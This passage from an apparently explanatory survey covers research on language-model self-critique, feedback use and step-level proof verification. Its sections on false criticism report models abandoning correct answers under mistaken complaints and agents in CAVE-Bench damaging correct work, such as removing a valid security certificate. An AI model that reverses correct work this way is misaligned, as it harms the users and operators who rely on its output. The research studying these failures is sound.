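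When a program decided when to stop but GPT-4 still wrote the feedback, the score was 40%. The harm therefore came mainly from the critic rejecting correct colourings. The critic's feedback was often false too, but the solver reached correct colourings about as often as with true feedback.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, extended the experiment to three more puzzles. In the Game of 24, the solver combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In Blocksworld, it plans moves that rearrange a set of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with its actions and conditions renamed; for example, one action is called "succumb" and requires "pain". The table gives the percentage of 100 problems that GPT-4 solved, followed by its error rates as a critic on separate sets of proposed solutions.

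| | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| Self-critique | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Sound checker says only "wrong" | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Sound checker names first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| 15 fresh attempts, sound checker picks | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| Majority vote over 15 attempts | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |
| False alarms by GPT-4 as critic | 20.7 | 95.8 | 15.5 | 97.1 |
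| Missed errors by GPT-4 as critic | 10.4 | 6.5 | 18.6 | 0.5 |

Self-critique failed almost completely on graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, where GPT-4 rejected nearly every correct solution. Its low rates of missed errors on these two puzzles do not show skill, because a critic that rejects almost everything will miss few errors. Self-critique helped on Blocksworld, where GPT-4 rejected correct solutions least often. In the Game of 24, GPT-4 sometimes worked out that an expression equals 24 and still marked it wrong.

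A low false-alarm rate isn't enough, though, if the critic also accepts bad work. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), an earlier Blocksworld experiment, GPT-4 accepted 54 of 55 valid final plans but also 38 of 45 invalid ones. This is partly because the loop stops as soon as the critic accepts a plan, so nearly every final plan is one it accepted, rightly or wrongly. The rate for invalid plans is much higher than the 18.6% in the table because the plans in the table had not been selected this way.

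In three of the four puzzles, naming the first error changed the score by at most two problems in 100 compared with just saying "wrong", and listing every error did no better. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from making many guesses and having a sound checker pick one. This fits three puzzles but not Blocksworld, where naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, well above the 68% from fresh attempts. The same kind of feedback brought no benefit in Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same logic, so a true criticism seems to help only if the solver understands the problem well enough to use it. In graph colouring, GPT-4 recoloured the points named in the feedback 94% of the time, but it did so just as readily when the complaint was false.

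Stechly and colleagues had a broader explanation for the failures. They argue that the usual reason for expecting checking to be easier than solving, that it takes a computer fewer steps, is irrelevant if a language model mostly retrieves patterns similar to its training data. Later results on planning are evidence against this as a general explanation. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025), models from 2024 checked their own plans one action at a time. The critique prompt lists the conditions that each action requires and how the action changes the blocks. For each action, the model checks the conditions and writes down the new arrangement. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on Blocksworld rose from 49.8% to 89.3%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 68% to 89.5%. The smaller Gemma-2 27B did not improve on this puzzle.

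These gains are measured against the first plan, so they don't show whether another method would have gained as much from the same computation. This objection is weaker here than in school mathematics, because majority voting barely helped GPT-4 on Blocksworld. A greater limit is that the method needs explicit rules, which a word problem like the one about Terry's yogurts doesn't supply. Bohnet and colleagues note that a planning problem lists the allowed actions and their conditions, so the critic can check every step against them.

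### Attempts to rescue self-correction

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) replied to Huang and colleagues in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*. They argue that self-correction works, provided that the prompts do not hint that the answer is wrong and the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, is zero. Under these conditions, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.92% to 76.00%, or to 76.49% when it gave its reasons before its verdict. These gains amount to one and seven more correct answers on 1,221 questions.

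That is very weak evidence of an ability to self-correct, but good evidence about the harm. The same version of GPT-3.5 had dropped to 38.1% when the prompt told it to find problems, so most of that drop came from the set-up. However, a neutral prompt and a temperature of zero don't always prevent harm. Huang and colleagues had already run Llama-2 with both, and it still lost 51 right answers on GSM8K.

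A larger comparison a year later found clearer gains, but only for some methods. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 correction methods on about 100 questions per dataset and averaged the results over several models. Baseline accuracy on GSM8K was 86.5%. RCI, the source of Huang and colleagues' prompts for this test, reached 87.0%. Self-Refine, which has the model write feedback and revise, reached 91.7%, and CoVe, which has it answer separate checking questions, reached 92.2%. Reflexion, designed to use outside tools, fell to 67.6% without them.

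Asking for step-by-step reasoning gave a score of 92.0% on GSM8K, and the best self-correction methods gained almost nothing over this change of prompt. Self-correction helped more on the harder MATH problems, where Self-Refine reached 81.8% and CoVe 79.3%, while step-by-step prompting fell slightly below the baseline of 75.1%. However, the main results don't compare self-correction with a majority vote.

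*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) combined self-correction with voting. Small open models generated eight solutions to each problem and revised each through four rounds of critique before a vote selected the answer. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 81.6%, against 79.0% for a vote over eight unrevised solutions. The much weaker Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 29.4% to 58.0%.

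They also tracked how often single corrections turned wrong answers right and right answers wrong. For some models and rounds, the harmful changes outnumbered the useful ones. Voting limits the damage when different solutions make different mistakes. In one geometry problem, one solution had the correct answer, 28°, after the second and third rounds but a wrong answer after the fourth. Five of the eight final answers were still correct, so 28° won the vote.

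The experiment does not fully meet either control. In every round, the model continues the solution, criticises it and corrects it, so eight solutions take 104 calls, while plain voting takes eight. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they matched the number of solutions but not the computation. They also tested the loop without the critique, and Qwen2.5-1.5B still reached 55.6%. The critiques therefore added only 2.4 points of its 28.6-point gain, and most of the rest came from rewriting the solution.

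### Models trained to reason at length

Reasoning models do much of their checking before they give an answer. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) offers one explanation for how they differ from ordinary models. Tsui placed the same errors either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. In 14 ordinary open models, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower in relative terms when the error was in the model's own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89.3% of this gap, so the models could often correct the error but didn't begin to do so unprompted.

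The training data support the same conclusion. The typical example in ordinary instruction data contains no words such as "Wait" or "However" that might signal a correction. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. But tests with inserted errors overstate the effect. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the models as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. A nudge to look again would therefore probably not be enough for most natural errors.

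Reasoning models have had mixed results from an additional review of their answers, as o1-mini did in the RealCritic tests. *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested one round of Self-Refine on two somewhat later reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and the open model DeepSeek-R1. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages. AIME is an American mathematics competition for strong school students.

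| Test (number of problems) | o3-mini: right at first | Repaired | Spoiled | DeepSeek-R1: right at first | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 (98) | 85 | 11 | 11 | 83 | 5 | 37 |
| Word sorting (80) | 72 | 7 | 9 | 78 | 1 | 8 |
| Checkmate in one move (75) | 26 | 3 | 14 | 13 | 8 | 9 |
| AIME 2024 (30) | 24 | 3 | 2 | 24 | 1 | 2 |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 22 | 2 | 2 | 19 | 6 | 4 |

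In the Game of 24, o3-mini corrected 11 of its 13 wrong answers but also changed 11 of its 85 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy stayed the same. On the AIME problems, the two models together corrected 12 answers and made 10 wrong, which shows no clear sign of help or harm in competition mathematics. DeepSeek-R1 changed 37 right answers to wrong ones in the Game of 24, though some of these may be due to answer format. With another method, in which the model checks its answer against a list of questions, o3-mini's right answers on the same puzzle fell from 85 to none, a drop that is hard to explain by bad reasoning alone.

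Wan and colleagues got better results by dropping the critique. In their method, the model restates the problem as a general template of quantities and constraints, then solves it again using the template. This raised average accuracy over the five tests from 73% to 78% for o3-mini and from 69% to 72% for DeepSeek-R1. Self-Refine lowered the same starting scores to 70% and 61%, respectively.

Both models date from early 2025. Newer models can do better, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the SIRIS tests, but GPT-5.6 Terra gained almost nothing in those tests. A further review is therefore not a safe default, even for recent models.

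## How solvers respond to false and true criticism

In the graph-colouring puzzles, GPT-4 changed the points named in a false complaint as readily as those named in a true one. The harm a critique does therefore depends on the solver as well as the critic.

Measuring a solver's part in this takes two rates. The *false-reversal rate* is the share of correct work that the solver breaks after mistaken criticism, and the *successful-correction rate* is the share of faulty work that it repairs after valid criticism. They play the roles of d and r in the formula for when feedback helps. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, combines them as

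balanced accuracy = ((1 − false-reversal rate) + successful-correction rate) / 2.

A solver that ignores all feedback never breaks correct work, so it scores perfectly when only false reversals are counted. But it also repairs no faulty work, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5. A solver that accepts every criticism gets at most 0.5, because it breaks all the correct work even if it repairs all the faulty work.

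### True criticism

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested models' ability to find errors separately from their ability to correct them. They collected 2,186 solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle, each labelled with its first error, if any. Five models then tried to find that error. GPT-4 did best, but it named the right step, or correctly reported no error, only 52.9% of the time.

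In the repair test, a program used the labels to cut off each faulty solution just before its first error. PaLM 2 then rewrote the next step, with up to eight tries to produce something different, and finished the solution. As a control, the program also cut off solutions at random places. All figures are percentages.

| Puzzle | Wrong answers repaired, true location | Wrong answers repaired, random location | Right answers spoiled, true location | Right answers spoiled, random location |
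|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 15.6 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9 | 20.4 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Logical deduction | 36.9 | 21.6 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0 | 10.6 | 0.0 | 8.9 |
| Closing brackets in order | 18.1 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 15.9 |

Models corrected 1.7 to 3.5 times as many wrong answers when they were given the true location of the mistake. Tyen and colleagues conclude that finding mistakes is the main bottleneck. But 56% to 82% of the wrong answers still stayed wrong, so the phrase "can correct them" in the paper's title overstates the result.

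Even when solvers were given the true location of an error, some right answers became wrong. In these cases, the original chain had happened to reach the right answer despite the error, and the rewritten chain did not. For the shuffled objects task, Tyen and colleagues calculate that accuracy would rise to 68.6% if it started at 50%, but would fall to 92.8% if it started at 99%.

PaLM 2 also never read a criticism in this test. The program had already removed the bad step, so the model could not defend it or misunderstand an explanation of what was wrong. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, put the criticism into words. After each wrong answer, the solver received one of three kinds of feedback and tried again, for up to ten rounds:

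- **Binary feedback** was only the sentence "The answer is wrong!"
- **Self-generated feedback** came from the solver itself, which saw the correct answer, and a worked solution where one existed, and explained which step had failed.
- **Strong-model feedback** came from GPT-4.1 mini, which saw the same material.

A filter masked the final answer if it appeared in the feedback. The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking. The nine tasks included competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), science and general-knowledge questions, five-digit multiplication, and an artificial version of multiplication with base-16 rules. As in the tests with oracle labels, solvers could revise only wrong answers.

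More informative feedback helped a lot. Llama-4-Maverick ended up solving 14 of the 30 AIME problems with binary feedback and 22 with strong-model feedback. But accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off below the target, the accuracy a solver would reach if it used all the sound feedback. The best solvers stayed 15% to 25% below the target on AIME and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA, the graduate-level science test. In the base-16 task, no solver got above 20%.

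GPQA gives the clearest evidence that solvers failed to use the feedback. Each question has four options, so a solver that ruled out every rejected option would be right by its fourth attempt. But Llama-4-Maverick was still wrong on about 14% of the questions after ten rounds of binary feedback. Jiang and colleagues observed that solvers kept choosing the same one or two options.

Another model, o4-mini, also sorted the errors that remained for the two Claude solvers. It classified between 62.8% and 100% of them, depending on the task, as "feedback resistance" and attributed most of the rest to poor feedback. "Feedback resistance" covers any failure to use clear feedback, including cases where the solver tries to follow it but can't do the mathematics.

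Some of the repetition may occur because most of the solvers ran at a temperature of zero. Raising the temperature each round barely helped. Having the solver write 25 answers and discarding those it had already tried helped more, but accuracy still fell short of the target.

Jiang and colleagues tested four possible causes:

- Confidence in the first answer did not predict whether the solver would improve.
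- Familiarity with the subject, estimated from Wikipedia page views, showed no consistent effect.
- The number of reasoning steps a problem needed had little to do with it.
- Different solvers got stuck on different questions, so a shared set of very hard problems could not explain the result.

The cause is therefore still open. One possible cause they did not test is confirmation bias, the habit of looking for support for an idea instead of testing alternatives. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) reports that models trained to avoid this habit in a rule-discovery puzzle also became better at correcting their answers to competition mathematics problems after being told they were wrong.

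Newer models use true criticism much better, at least on easier material. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good answers and asked models to improve them. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without it.

In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models revise texts to meet rules about length and wording, while a program reported every remaining fault. After up to eight revisions, GPT-5.6 Sol met all the rules in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, but the weakest of the 19 models did so in only 17.4%. Large gaps remained when models started from the same draft. When Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B each revised GLM's drafts, Llama succeeded in 85.4% of cases and GLM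 in 8.3%, so the difference came from the model receiving the feedback. Meeting such rules is very different from repairing a proof, so these results don't show that models no longer plateau in hard mathematics.

### False criticism

Bui's October 2026 paper tests a way to protect correct work. Before reading any feedback, the solver privately lists its main claims, with the evidence for each and its confidence in it. The solver then follows a rule for responding to criticism of a claim. If it was confident and the criticism is vague, it keeps the work and asks what failed. If the criticism is specific, it checks the reported fault first. If it was unsure, it asks a question or fixes the claim.

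One experiment tested five Gemini models on 20 finished reports and calculations. Fifteen were correct and received mistaken complaints, while the other five were flawed and received valid corrections. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Method | False reversals | Successful corrections | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 54.7% (41 of 75) | 96% (24 of 25) | 0.71 |
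| Record written after the complaint | 45.3% (34 of 75) | 96% (24 of 25) | 0.75 |
| Record written before the complaint | 12.0% (9 of 75) | 92% (23 of 25) | 0.90 |

Most of the difference came from whether the solver wrote the record before or after reading the criticism. Bui's explanation is that a solver that has already read the criticism writes a weaker record that agrees with it. There were only 25 flawed cases, too few to show whether the record also made solvers slightly worse at accepting valid corrections.

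A larger test used 476 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Half of the hints challenged a right answer, and the other half pointed out a real error. Telling a solver to stand firm reduced false reversals but also made it reject more valid hints. The claim record raised balanced accuracy by 5.7 to 7.4 percentage points for the four models tested, a much smaller gain than in the table.

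The benefit was also smaller for stronger models. In another test on the same exam, false reversals by Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite fell from 70.2% to 14.9%. For Gemini 4.0 Argon, the strongest model, they fell only from 7.5% to 6.2%, and its final accuracy dropped from 68.1% to 63.8%. Most of the mistaken complaints in Bui's interactive tests were brief objections with no failing case. A critic that writes a page of plausible but false reasons may be harder for solvers to resist.

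False alarms don't always do damage, even when a model acts on them. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) reports a November 2026 repeat of an earlier code review study. Six current models reviewed short Python and Java programs. When a model rejected a program, it had to explain the fault and supply a fix, so it was both critic and solver.

In 406 cases, the reviewers rejected a program labelled correct and supplied a usable fix. After the edits, 335 programs still passed their tests, 50 failed and 21 did not run, so 17.5% of the edits did damage. But some of the programs labelled correct had real defects, which the reviewers had often identified. Excluding those programs, the damage rate was 28.9% (35 of 121 edits). When the reviewers rejected a program that was known to be buggy, their fix passed the tests 93.1% of the time.

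These rates strongly favour revision. If 10 of 100 programs are buggy, then with the corrected labels, reviewers wrongly reject 5.9% of the 90 good programs, and revision breaks 28.9% of those, or about 1.5 programs. It repairs about nine of the 10 buggy ones. Revision would lower the number of working programs only if more than about 98% already worked.

This result probably does not carry over to mathematics. A programmer can rewrite a correct function in many ways without breaking it, so most unnecessary edits are harmless. When a problem has a single numerical answer, any change to a right answer makes it wrong. The tests may also have missed some of the damage, since some programs had only three tests.

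Agents that work with files and live services can do more lasting harm. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces CAVE-Bench, a set of 365 non-mathematical agent tasks in which a message falsely blames finished, correct work for a later problem. In one task, a manager blames a valid security certificate for a fault, and removing the certificate can cut off the website's secure connections. Of 14 models, Claude Sonnet 5 damaged correct work least often, in 12.5% of runs, and MiniMax-M2.7 most often, in 60.06%.

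Mao and colleagues deliberately gave the agent files that contained reasons to keep the work but not the evidence needed to settle the accusation. The right response was therefore to leave the work alone and ask for more information. A mathematics solver is usually better placed because it can recheck the disputed step. The benchmark also contains no valid accusations, so it doesn't test whether an agent that leaves correct work alone would still repair real faults.

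In 11.5% of its runs, Claude Opus 5 cited the evidence for keeping the work and then damaged it anyway. These were more than half of the runs in which it did damage. For two other models, requiring new, checkable evidence before any reversal cut the share of damaging runs from 41.9% to 13.2%.

### Deference or uncertainty

There are two main explanations for why solvers give in to false criticism. The solver may defer to whoever is speaking, which researchers call *sycophancy*, or it may be uncertain about the answer, in which case changing it may be reasonable.

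Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured the uncertainty of seven models by asking them the same multiple-choice questions in medicine, economics and business 50 or 100 times and recording how much the answers varied. They then suggested a new, wrong option. On economics questions, the models switched to it 37.6% of the time on average if their answers had varied and 10.1% if they had not. On medical diagnosis, the figures were 39.6% and 29.0%.

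Uncertainty therefore matters, but it can't explain all the switching. Llama-3.3-70B switched on 77.2% of the economics questions where its answers varied and only 7.0% of the others. But its answers rarely varied, so about two-thirds of its switches came on questions where it had given the same answer every time. Guo and colleagues count these switches as pure sycophancy. That goes a little too far, because a model can give the same answer consistently without having good grounds for it. Switching was also more common when the suggestion seemed to come from an expert, which fits deference but could also be a sensible response to better information.

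Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested whether the way an argument is presented affects whether a model accepts it. They took right and wrong answers from different models and showed them to a model that disagreed. The model accepted the opposing argument more often when it came as a user's reply than when both answers appeared side by side for judgement. Uncertainty about the question or the argument can't explain this difference, because both stayed the same. Models were also more likely to accept a challenge that came with detailed reasoning, even if the reasoning led to a wrong answer. This is a problem for written critiques, because an invented flaw usually comes with an explanation.

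Simply telling a model that its answer is wrong can also have a strong effect. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), critiques that included the phrase "you previously evaluated incorrectly" made models abandon correct judgements. Without the phrase, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2 abandoned none. But the samples had only 20 correct cases per model, and zero out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

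*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) compared negative feedback with a neutral request to review the answer. When told that its answer was wrong, regardless of whether it was, a chemistry model abandoned 22% to 32% of its correct answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. The negative feedback lowered accuracy by 3.2 to 3.7 percentage points at an early stage of training and by 8.7 to 9.2 points at the last stage. The loss was largest after preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. This suggests that training can make a solver more compliant without making it better at correcting itself.

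Solvers also give too much weight to criticism that does not come from a human user, so deference to users does not fully explain their response. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, had models choose between two latitudes for a city and then gave them advice from a second, fictitious model with a stated accuracy. Stating the accuracy makes it possible to calculate how much the advice should change a model's confidence. For example, a solver that is 80% sure should become 63% sure after an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, so it should keep its answer. The models gave opposing advice more weight than this calculation allows.

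The same experiment also showed that models tend to keep their own answers. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when that answer was hidden. A solver can therefore favor its own answer and still overreact to criticism, which may be why the same kinds of model ignore true feedback in one test and accept false feedback in another.

For mathematics, the evidence that solvers defer to criticism is mostly indirect, since these experiments used multiple-choice questions, chemistry and judgements about causes. It still suggests that a system could take an easy precaution by showing the solver its own solution and the critic's objection side by side and asking which is right, without saying that the solver has made a mistake.

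## Hard2Verify: finding the wrong step in Olympiad proofs

A model can reliably choose between a solution and an objection only if it can check the disputed step. Proofs are especially hard to check because they have no final number to compare with an answer key. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit et al., October 2025) tests how well models check steps in proofs from recent mathematical Olympiads.

Pandit and colleagues took 80 problems from ten recent competition sets, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), its shortlists of candidate problems, and the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates. Three leading models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, each wrote a step-by-step solution to every problem. After removing unsuitable responses, they had 200 solutions with 1,860 steps. Mathematicians labelled 780 of those steps incorrect, and none of these errors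 had been planted.

Grading one solution took 90 minutes on average, and reviewing the grades took another hour. The annotators could consult official solutions and use the web, Python and LLMs. A verifier gets only the problem and the solution to be graded, so its score is not a fair comparison with human experts.

The annotators could mark a step correct only if its calculations were right, it followed from correct earlier steps, and any theorem it used applied and was properly stated. If a step claimed that a second case "follows by a similar argument", they had to check that it did. A step that builds on an error is wrong even if its own work is sound. In an example from the guidelines, one step states that 1 + 1 = 3 and the next adds 5 to get 8, and both steps are wrong. Step 3 of the faulty pencil solution is wrong for the same reason, although its subtraction is right.

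One early mistake can therefore produce many wrong steps. The published percentages imply that 42 of the 200 solutions had no wrong step and the other 158 averaged about five. Of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions, 4 had no wrong step.

### Why high scores on ProcessBench did not carry over

In the earlier standard test, *ProcessBench* (2024), Zheng and colleagues asked models to find the first error in each of 3,400 solutions. In one problem, the solver must find a whole number n from 0 to 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The solver correctly subtracts 360° to get cos 208°, but then uses the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign. The verifier has to identify this step. The correct rule, cos θ = cos(360° − θ), gives n = 152.

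Most ProcessBench problems have a short answer like this one. By Pandit and colleagues' count, only 10.3% are open-ended, against 78.5% in Hard2Verify. A verifier can check a short answer against one it has worked out itself or memorized in training. The ProcessBench solutions also came from weaker models, all from the open Qwen and Llama families. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions they collected, mostly because the annotators could not agree, and this probably removed many of the subtlest errors.

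Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a leading process reward model on ProcessBench, scored a balanced F1 of 78.3 out of 100 there for identifying the first error, but 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary LLM, fell from 58.0 to 2.5. The drop has no single clear cause, because the two tests differ in several ways, including the difficulty of the problems, the strength of the solvers and the standard of justification. The rule about carried-over errors can't explain it, because a first error doesn't depend on an earlier one. The process reward model's Hard2Verify score is also fairly uncertain, since its published rates are consistent with a sample of only 100 solutions, 18 of them flawless.

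### Results for 29 verifiers

Pandit and colleagues tested 23 LLMs and six process reward models. The table shows ten of them. The first two columns are percentages of steps, and the last two are balanced F1 scores.

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Balanced F1, all steps | Balanced F1, first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4 | 78.7 | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2 | 78.6 | 83.1 | 52.5 |
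| o3 | 95.1 | 62.3 | 75.3 | 57.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5 | 61.7 | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.3 | 47.6 | 62.3 | 45.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5 | 43.7 | 60.4 | 39.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2 | 14.1 | 24.7 | 21.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4 | 10.1 | 18.4 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5 | 22.1 | 35.5 | 37.3 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 51.6 | 25.5 | 34.1 | 8.4 |

The weaker LLMs failed by accepting nearly everything. Llama-3.3-70B accepted about 90% of the wrong steps and found the first error in only 2 of the 158 flawed solutions. Not every process reward model failed this way. Skywork-PRM-7B accepted three-quarters of the wrong steps but also rejected almost half of the correct ones, so it could barely tell correct steps from wrong ones.

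GPT-5 scored much higher at labeling all steps than at finding the first error, partly because of the strict rule. Suppose a solution has ten steps, the first error is in step 3, and every later step depends on it. A verifier that marks steps as wrong only from step 4 onward still labels nine of the ten steps correctly, but it fails to identify the first error.

GPT-5 flagged at least one step in 148 of the 158 flawed solutions, but when asked for the first wrong step, it named the right one in only 99. A solver that received one of the wrong answers as feedback would often look for the mistake in the wrong place.

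Pandit and colleagues also tried asking models to label every step, then taking the first step marked wrong, instead of asking for the first error directly. This raised GPT-5's score from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8, perhaps because it made them inspect each step. But it lowered the score of Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, from 45.2 to 33.6.

Pandit and colleagues treat 50 as the score for random guessing. That is far too high for finding the first error, because the verifier has to pick the right step. A verifier that tossed a coin to decide whether there was an error, and then picked one of about nine steps at random, would score about 10. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored well above that, and Llama-3.3-70B scored below it.

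### A missed error and what made it hard to see

In a solution to problem A6 of the 2023 IMO shortlist, Gemini 2.5 Pro treated two polynomials as identical and matched their coefficients, though it had shown only that they were equal at one input. Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning this gap, but a human annotator noticed that the equality "holds only at one point".

A simpler pair of polynomials shows the error. The expressions x² + 1 and 3x − 1 are equal only at x = 1 and x = 2, and their coefficients differ. Two polynomials of degree two or less are guaranteed to be identical only if they agree at three or more points.

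The error is easy to miss because the equality holds where the proof establishes it, and matching coefficients is a standard technique. But the proof doesn't show that the equality, as established, justifies matching coefficients. A verifier that checks only whether each formula looks right or whether the method is familiar would find nothing wrong with this step.

Omitted cases are hard to see for the same reason. On problem A1 of the 2024 shortlist, Claude Sonnet 4 used Weyl's equidistribution theorem, which says that the fractional parts of the multiples of an irrational number spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model split a number into a whole part and a fraction, but covered only the case where the whole part was odd and the fraction was at least 2/3, omitting the case where the whole part was even and the fraction was below 1/3. It also didn't explain exactly how the theorem gave the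 result. Seed-OSS-36B accepted this step as well.

Sometimes a valid argument proves less than the solution claims. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, give an example from Hard2Verify that involves the equation

r^k + r^(k−1) + … + r − k = 0.

The solution claims that every root except r = 1 has an absolute value below 1. For k = 2 the left side factors into (r − 1)(r + 2), so −2 is a root and the claim is false. The solution's triangle inequality argument rules out other roots with an absolute value of exactly 1, but it does not rule out roots with larger absolute values. In fact, every other root has an absolute value above 1, because if the absolute value of r is at most 1, the k powers of r can add up to k only when r = 1. The solution then uses the false claim to conclude that the differences between terms of a sequence converge to a constant, and the rest of that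 case depends on this conclusion.

An error can also lie in how one step uses another, even when both look fine separately. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes a solution to problem 6 of the 2024 IMO that proves a set cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma uses this result as if all the nonzero members of the set had the same sign, but the set {1, −2} meets the first condition and not the second. To catch the error, a verifier has to compare the lemma with the exact wording of a result it read much earlier.

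A small example is enough to refute several of these steps, so the errors are easy to confirm once someone has pointed them out. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) distinguishes identifying an error, which requires a verifier to search the whole solution for anything that might be wrong, from checking a proposed error, which only requires deciding whether that one objection holds.

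### Longer reasoning and majority votes

Pandit and colleagues tried two ways of using more computation for each verdict, one of which was to let the verifier reason for longer. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, balanced F1 on all steps rose from 59.7 to 70.9 for gpt-oss-20B and from 61.5 to 74.6 for gpt-oss-120B. GPT-5 improved by 12.3% in relative terms.

The other approach was to take a majority vote on each step from several quick judgements by gpt-oss-20B at its lowest setting. Voting over 4 to 16 judgements was little better than using a single judgement. Pandit and colleagues suggest that a verifier has to work through a proof in order, so more thought about each step helps more than several quick readings.

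Another likely reason is that majority voting reinforces whatever a verifier usually does. Suppose it catches a certain error in 40% of its runs, and the runs are independent. A majority of five runs then catches the error only 32% of the time. If one flag is enough to reject the step, five runs catch it 92% of the time. But this rule also rejects more correct steps. A verifier that rejects a certain correct step in 5% of single runs will reject it 23% of the time over five.

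Wang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They combined the judgements of five models in three ways: a majority vote, a union of all steps that any model flagged, and a deliberation in which the models argue until a moderator ends the discussion. They did this with two groups, one of five small and medium-sized open models and one of five stronger models, including GPT-5.4.

| Method | Wrong steps caught, open models (%) | Flagged steps that were wrong, open models (%) | Balanced F1, open models | Balanced F1, group with GPT-5.4 |
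|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 50.3 | 85.0 | 65.4 | 83.9 |
| Majority vote | 38.2 | 92.5 | 54.9 | 75.0 |
| Union | 78.5 | 74.2 | 79.4 | 81.5 |
| Deliberation | 77.4 | 78.3 | 80.8 | 84.4 |

Majority voting did worse than the best single model in both groups, because the models rarely flagged exactly the same steps. Taking the union of the flagged steps helped the open models a lot, since each had missed many errors. It lowered the score in the group with GPT-5.4, because GPT-5.4 already caught most errors and the other models added false alarms. Most of the benefit seems to come from pooling several readings, and deliberation seems to add fairly little.

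The readings can all come from the same model. Three copies of gpt-oss-120B scored between 67.3 and 69.3 separately and 82.3 after deliberating. Barkallah and colleagues ran the smaller GPT-5.4 mini eight times on Hard2Verify and rejected a step if any run flagged it. This caught about 90% of the wrong steps, with or without rewriting the proof first, but also produced more false alarms.

More false alarms don't necessarily make the feedback harmful, though. Wang and colleagues had a group of open models review 1,920 solutions by Nemotron 3 Super to AIME problems. The reviewers flagged 372 of the 384 solutions with wrong answers, but also 505 of the 1,536 with right answers. Some of those 505 flags may have been correct, since a solution can reach the right answer through a faulty step.

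Nemotron was then given the criticisms and attempted the flagged problems again. It corrected 181 wrong answers and changed 18 right ones to wrong, raising overall accuracy from 80.0% to 88.5%. When it was given only the locations of the supposed errors, it corrected 146, changed 27 to wrong and reached 86.2%. The experiment had no retry without feedback, so part of both gains may come from having a second attempt. The difference between the two versions is better evidence that the descriptions of the errors helped.

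### Does a good solver make a good verifier?

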